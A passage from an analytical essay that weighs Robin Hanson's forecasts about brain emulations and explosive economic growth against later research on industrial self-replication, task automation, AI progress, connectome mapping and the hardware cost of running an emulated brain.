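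In a more realistic version, machines take over jobs one by one, starting with those where people have the smallest advantage. In the IEEE Spectrum article, Hanson compares this to water rising over a landscape. Machines do the flooded jobs, and people on dry land earn more because the work around them has become cheaper. Mass-produced cars raised the pay of machinists and car designers but lowered that of saddle makers. Many jobs might lie on a wide plateau, particularly if the machines are ems, whose abilities resemble ours. The water could then cover most of those jobs quickly. In one of Hanson's examples, machines go from doing a quarter of all job types to doing three quarters in four years.

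Hanson called his estimate of an 18-month doubling time conservative, and raising the exponents by a fifth brings it below six months. Both of his arguments imply that growth would jump, but 18 months is roughly 40 times longer than the two weeks he estimated from history.

### How fast industry can copy itself

In *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, estimates how long the whole supply chain would take to reproduce itself. He uses American government data on what each of 398 industries buys from the others, how much equipment it needs and how quickly that equipment wears out. He assumes that AI and robots do all the work, that production has shifted heavily towards construction, machinery and metals, and that other technology stays as it is today.

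If labour were free and all output were reinvested, plants running at their present hours could double the economy in 1.1 years. That corresponds to a production time of about 20 months in the example above, instead of two. Running plants around the clock would help, but Binder then adds several obstacles one at a time:

| Assumption added | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour, plants running day and night | 0.85 | 10 months |
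| Robots and computers cost money | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Mining and energy need more capital | 0.70 | 12 months |
| Deliveries and construction take time | 0.59 | 14 months |
| People consume part of the output | 0.32 | 26 months |

The cost of the artificial workers themselves makes little difference. Binder assumes that 10^15 operations per second can match a brain, which is close to Hanson's figure from 1994. On that assumption, one server replaces over a hundred workers and pays for itself in about a week. Even if robots and computing cost ten times as much as Binder expects, the 11 months in the second row would increase only to 18.

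Energy is a tighter limit. Building enough capital for an economy four times the present size would use up most of the remaining oil. The 0.79 in the table would fall to 0.45 if the economy ran on solar power with batteries, or to 0.50 if it ran on nuclear power. Later in the series, Binder says that with current technology, energy limits growth more than any other sector. Scarcer metal ores matter much less. Some readers doubted that chip production could double every year. Binder replied that chips are too small a share of capital to hold growth back, though he had not studied them in detail.

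Construction time matters more as growth gets faster. Binder illustrates this with a simple economy in which new capital starts work only after a delay. Adding a three-month delay to the earlier example raises the doubling time from 2.8 to 4.4 months, and a one-year delay raises it to 7.9 months. With the one-year delay, making production twice as fast would cut the doubling time only to 5.8 months. Hanson accepts that there may be other such limits. He said in 2012 that if people and organisations can handle only so much change, growth can go no faster than they can handle.

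Binder thinks that redesigning production could cut the doubling time to between four and eight months, before allowing for consumption. Firms would no longer need offices. They could use cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, and return to some methods from as far back as 1947 that used more labour and less machinery. Doubling in weeks probably requires a different kind of industry. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The industrial explosion*, also estimate that robot factories could copy themselves about once a year with current physical technology, and that copying in days or weeks would require microscopic machines that nobody has yet built.

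These growth estimates support Hanson's mechanism even without ems, because a robot running on trained AI adds to the workforce just as an em would. They give little support to his doubling times of weeks. They also assume full automation and do not show that it will happen.

### Tasks that still need people

Hanson's model allows for some jobs that only humans can do, perhaps because rich people like being served by a real person. If such jobs keep a fifth of labour's original role, the economy after automation doubles every 27 months instead of every 18. The slowdown is this small because, in his formula, a large enough supply of everything else can make up for a shortage of human work.

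*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) assumes instead that tasks are "weak links", so that plenty of one cannot make up for too little of another. In a simple case of the paper's formula, workers are split evenly among ten equally important tasks. If machines do nine of the tasks in unlimited amounts, output rises tenfold. Moving all the workers to the tenth task raises it tenfold again. After that, output grows only if there are more workers or they get better at the tenth task.

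Jones and Tonetti fitted their model to American data on past automation and let machines help with research as well as production. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth accelerates for at least fifty years but reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, incomes in the model become infinite around 2060, but only once machines take over the last of the weak links, the tasks that limit total output.

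This is compatible with Binder's result. He argues that economists who predict slow growth are in effect predicting that full automation won't happen, which is a claim about technology. Cheap ems with good robot bodies would remove almost all the weak links at once, whereas AI that masters one task at a time might raise growth only modestly until very few tasks were left.

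## How deep learning and brain research have tested the order

Hanson's 1994 essay considers two ways to get a human-level mind onto a computer. Programmers can write one, or technicians can port one from a brain. Deep learning is a third way. Engineers start with a large neural network whose parameters are random numbers. They have it predict the next word of a text, compare the prediction with the real word, and adjust the parameters to shrink the error. After an enormous number of these corrections, the network can draft a contract or find a bug in a program. Programmers didn't write instructions for either task, and nobody understands in detail how the network does them.

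In terms of Hanson's comparison with old software, training a language model is like collecting a huge record of the old program's output and adjusting a new program until it produces the same sort of thing. The engineer ignores both the old program and the old machine. The physician Maximilian Schons makes a similar distinction in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*. He reserves "emulation" for models that recreate a brain's internal workings, and he calls language models simulations because they match only outward behaviour.

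Training neural networks undercuts Hanson's premise that human-level software will stay out of reach until brain scans are ready. He reasoned that intelligence is extremely hard to design, which may well be true. But the great attraction of ems was that people could make a mind without understanding how it works. Training has the same attraction, and it doesn't require scanning a brain.

Hanson expected hardware to be good enough before software was, but with training, more computing power produces better software. The basic training method predates his essay, but when he wrote it, nobody had enough computing power or digital text to achieve today's results.

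### Trained AI in late 2026

Until recently, forecasting world events was a job for unusually skilled people. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reported in November that AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on traditional questions, such as who will win an election. The leading systems are specialised products from startups, but general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind. Researchers don't yet know how well these systems do on less traditional questions, such as how one event would change the chance of another.

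Progress has also been faster than most people predicted. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with actual progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it too. The heads of AI companies were a little too optimistic, and most of what they expected within six months took six to eighteen. This counts against Hanson's survey, which gave more weight to long experience in the field than to enthusiasm about recent results.

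Some forecasters expect AI to take over programming within a few years. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one forecaster moved his median date for a fully automated programmer from late 2029 to mid 2028, and a colleague's forecast moved by a similar amount. An AI company with such a programmer would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

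### Hanson's later forecasts

Hanson has consistently argued for much later dates. In 2008 he debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who then wrote on the same blog. Yudkowsky thought AI might improve very suddenly in a single place, a scenario they called "foom", and that nobody could do much about it once it began. Hanson thought this possible but overrated. In a later interview with Hanania, *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*, he put the chance of a fast AI takeoff ending the world below 1 percent.

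Hanson gave his reasons in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), where he still thought human-level AI was at least a century away. The central question for him was how "lumpy" progress is, meaning how much of it comes in a few big jumps. Suppose the average wait is 200 years. If human-level AI depends on one great discovery that could come at any time, the chance of it arriving next year is about half a percent, the same as in any other year. If it depends on thousands of small advances, the wait will be close to 200 years and the chance of it arriving next year is almost nothing.

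Hanson thought the second picture was closer to the truth. In every academic field, the few most cited papers account for only a small share of all citations, and the record speeds of locomotives rose fairly smoothly. He accepted that AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, was a jump, but thought it no larger than other jumps in seventy years of computing.

Hanson may have been right that AI would progress smoothly rather than in sudden jumps. Language models have improved through a long series of larger training runs and better methods, with several companies close together, which looks more like his picture than Yudkowsky's. But smooth progress can be fast, so he may still have been wrong about when human-level AI would arrive. His estimate of a century also depended on how far the field had to go and how fast it was moving, and for both he relied on the impressions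 of veteran researchers.

Hanson also told AI Impacts that intelligence consists mainly of having many tools, none of them fully general. The forecasting results count against this view, because separate tools are less necessary when a general model trails purpose-built systems by six months.

After GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E made news, a magazine asked several people to name the year by which human-level AI had a 50% chance of arriving. In *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, Hanson answered 2150. He was "pretty sure" it would not come within thirty years and offered to bet on it. He recalled leaving graduate school in 1983 because AI demonstrations had convinced him that machines would soon overtake people, and he said similar demonstrations had appeared in every decade since 1950. He guessed that ems were "a bit more likely" than language models to reach human level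 first.

Hanson preferred to judge AI by its share of the world's income. Human workers earn far more of that income than machines do, machines more than computers, and computers more than AI. He advised people to worry about displacement when AI's share is high, and noted that it was low and rising slowly. This is a better test than an impressive demonstration, because customers pay only for work they can use. But the warning could come late, because if rival firms sell AI work for little more than the cost of running it, AI could do much of the world's mental work while earning a small share of its income.

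On the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Hanson discussed reaching full human-level AI in the next 60 to 90 years, and a pause in innovation that could last several centuries. In a later interview, ten years after the book, he told Info-Tech Research Group that he had come to fear, and maybe even expect, that the future it described would be "put off for longer than I had hoped" (*AI Is Probably the End of Humanity (and Why That's OK)*). He said ems were "not obviously" the first kind of human-level AI we would get, but he still gave them "a substantial chance" of being first.

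### Could ems win back the work?

Hanson's strongest case for *The Age of Em* no longer requires ems to come first. He makes it in *Why Age of Em Will Happen*, an Overcoming Bias post where he gives the book an 80 percent chance of being a useful guide. He wrote the post before language models were widely used.

Hanson starts by asking why some old technologies survive. Asphalt has almost entirely replaced gravel on busy roads, but people still walk, wear wool and build with wood. An old technology lasts when the advantage of the new one varies a lot from one use to another. Mental work is extremely varied, as are people and computer programs, so he expects brains to keep doing some of it for a long time.

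Computers might eventually outperform brains because hardware keeps improving while the brain stays the same. Ems would remove that advantage because they can run on the same chips as any other software, and they would then take back many of the jobs that people had recently lost to computers. Hanson also thinks that brains are far better integrated than ordinary programs, which engineers assemble from separate modules. Modular systems are quicker to build, but he argues that they become harder to change with age, so artificial software might need a very long time to match brains at what they do best.

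The argument depends on AI remaining a varied collection of tools. Hanson allows that if one team invented a general system that did nearly everything better, it could quickly displace people or ems, but he calls that scenario "pretty crazy". Trained AI fits neither description well. No single team has exclusive control of it, and it is spreading through the economy job by job. But the leading models are all large networks trained in similar ways, and the same model can translate, write programs and give legal advice. These models also aren't built from modules in the way Hanson describes, so his point about integration applies to them much less.

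The 80 percent figure also doesn't include dates. Hanson's proposed bet starts only when an em is as cheap as the median human worker. The bet is then on whether more than some share of world income goes to em work within some number of doublings of the economy. He left both numbers blank. Ems that cost more than the median worker therefore can't prove him wrong, because the bet hasn't started. Sharing hardware with AI helps ems only if they don't need far more of it than AI does.

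### How far emulation has got

Brain emulation has made progress since the book. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, estimated that mapping a mouse's connectome, the wiring diagram of its 70 million neurons, would take up to 17 years. Paying people to correct the computer's tracing errors would cost $7 billion to $21 billion. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, thinks about $100 million and five years might now be enough. Researchers can swell brain tissue to twenty times its size, so that ordinary light microscopes can pick out synapses. Google's PATHFINDER, a trained neural network, cuts human correction work by a factor of about 80.

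Working models are much further behind. The worm *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons, and scientists have had its wiring diagram since 1986, but nobody has made a convincing digital worm. A wiring diagram doesn't show how strong each connection is or how each cell responds. Researchers need recordings from living animals to find this out, and they have recorded only about half of the worm's neurons at once, in worms that couldn't move.

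A group at Berkeley got further with the fruit fly in 2024. They gave every neuron in the model the same properties and set the strength of each connection by multiplying its number of synapses by a single constant. When they activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to the neurons that control feeding, much as it does in a real fly. But most of the model brain was inactive, and the model could not fly, learn or court a mate.

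In 2026 the Janelia research campus released a map of about 166,700 neurons in a male fly. The map includes the nerve cord that carries signals between brain and body, so programmers can connect a model to a virtual body. Videos soon appeared of fly brains apparently playing Doom, Minecraft and the rhythm game Beat Saber. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026) examined how they worked and concluded that "we have not uploaded flies". The Beat Saber fly had learned a single track and made little use of what it saw. In other projects, programmers had trained a flexible controller on top of the connectome, so the wiring hardly mattered. Flies are also an easier case than people because, according to Mineault, their wiring is similar from one fly to the next and drives much of what they do, while learning shapes far more of the mammalian cortex.

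Learning is the largest gap. Existing models mostly lack plasticity, meaning that their connections stay fixed. A human brain model with fixed connections might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it could not form a lasting memory. To find the rules of plasticity, researchers would have to follow individual synapses for hours or days. The methods that map whole circuits in enough detail work only on dead tissue, so each sample shows a single moment. Small errors could matter a great deal, since common sedatives that act on one type of receptor can stop a person forming new memories. An em that couldn't learn would be useless for most jobs, and Hanson's argument that copies would retrain for other trades would fail.

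The largest attempt at a human-scale brain model is still far from an emulation. In 2024, a team at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion simple neurons on about 14,000 graphics chips. They guessed the wiring from an MRI scan of one of the researchers, which was far too coarse to show individual cells, and included only a tenth to a fifth of the real number of synapses. The model ran at 1/120 of natural speed.

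Schons optimistically estimates that the first human brain emulation will arrive in the late 2040s and cost tens of billions of dollars, if researchers first succeed with a much smaller brain. He says it could easily take 20 to 50 years longer, which could mean the late 2090s. He also expects the first human models to combine data from many people rather than copy particular individuals, so ems would come later still.

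Even so, Schons's whole range falls within the century Hanson allowed in 2016. Ems look unlikely to come first mainly because AI has advanced much faster than Hanson expected.

### What an em would cost to run

The cost of the scan matters less when it is spread across many copies. If a scan cost $20 billion and employers ran ten million copies, it would add $2,000 to the price of each. Employers would, however, have to pay the running costs of every copy.

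The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, which Schons led, includes a detailed brain model that needs 1.4 × 10^19 operations per second, or 14,000 times the 10^15 that Hanson assumed in 1994. Nvidia's H100 chip, a common unit for measuring AI hardware, does about 6.7 × 10^13 operations per second of the kind that brain models use. At that rate, the model would need about 210,000 chips.

Most synapses are idle at any moment, so a program that skips the idle ones needs much less arithmetic. But the chips still have to store the state of every synapse, so memory becomes the limit. With this saving, a detailed human model would need perhaps 10,000 to 40,000 chips. Schons gives 20,000 for a human model with the simplest possible neurons. The table assumes a chip rents for $2 an hour.

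| Human brain model at natural speed | Chips | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson's 1994 memory assumption | 1,600 | $3,100 |
| Simplest neurons | 20,000 | $40,000 |
| Detailed neurons, skipping idle synapses | 10,000–40,000 | $20,000–$80,000 |
| Detailed neurons, updating every synapse | 210,000 | $420,000 |

The first row comes from Hanson's assumption that an em needs 10^15 bits of fast memory, or 125 terabytes. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so one em would need about 1,560 of them. Even on Hanson's figures, an em today would cost far more than almost any employee.

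Falling from $40,000 an hour to $20 is a 2,000-fold drop, or about 11 halvings. Hanson's growth model has computer prices halving every two years, so this would take about 22 years, until about 2048, around Schons's optimistic date for the first emulation. Reaching a twentieth of the human wage, as in the earlier wage example, would take about nine more years. If the price of fast memory keeps falling at that rate, high running costs today are a weak objection to cheap ems in the second half of the century.

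The hardware needed to run an em is a much stronger objection to ems winning work back from AI. One copy of a leading AI model might occupy 8 to 16 chips today, so the 20,000 chips that run one em could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of the AI. Cheaper chips wouldn't change that ratio. To compete, an em would have to be worth more than a thousand AI workers, or do something they couldn't do at all. Speed wouldn't help much either, because delays in passing signals between chips would probably limit such an em to about five times human speed with present connections, well short of Hanson's managers, who run at 21 times the usual speed.

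Simpler brain models could change the ratio. If most of the detail inside a neuron doesn't affect behaviour, engineers can leave it out. They might also train a smaller neural network to imitate a detailed emulation, which would make the result partly an em and partly a trained AI. The network could imitate a person's next few seconds of thought well. It would be much harder to confirm that its memories and opinions changed as the original's would over several years, and generating the training data might mean running the expensive, detailed emulation for that long.

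### Emulation with AI's help

AI may also help neuroscientists create ems sooner than they could alone. PATHFINDER has already automated much of the most laborious step in mapping a brain. More capable systems could design experiments, work out how neurons change during learning, and find simpler models that reproduce the neurons' behavior.

Schons doubts that gains like these will multiply across the whole project. The project has dozens of interdependent steps, and many involve handling tissue, which can go only as fast as the chemistry allows. Neurons grown in a dish need one to three months to mature before researchers can test them. Preparing and imaging a human brain would take months, and since the scan destroys the brain, a careful team would test the whole process on mice first. Even if AI did all the thinking, completing the project in a year would be fast.

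Money is another constraint. Schons estimates that the world spent about $8 billion on basic neuroscience over ten years, and only a few hundred researchers work on brain emulation. Hanson expected the profits from copied workers to pay for the last stage of development. If AI already does that work, investors lose that motive, and the money has to come from people who want emulations for other reasons. Schons hopes to use them to test treatments for mental illness and to study how brains compute.
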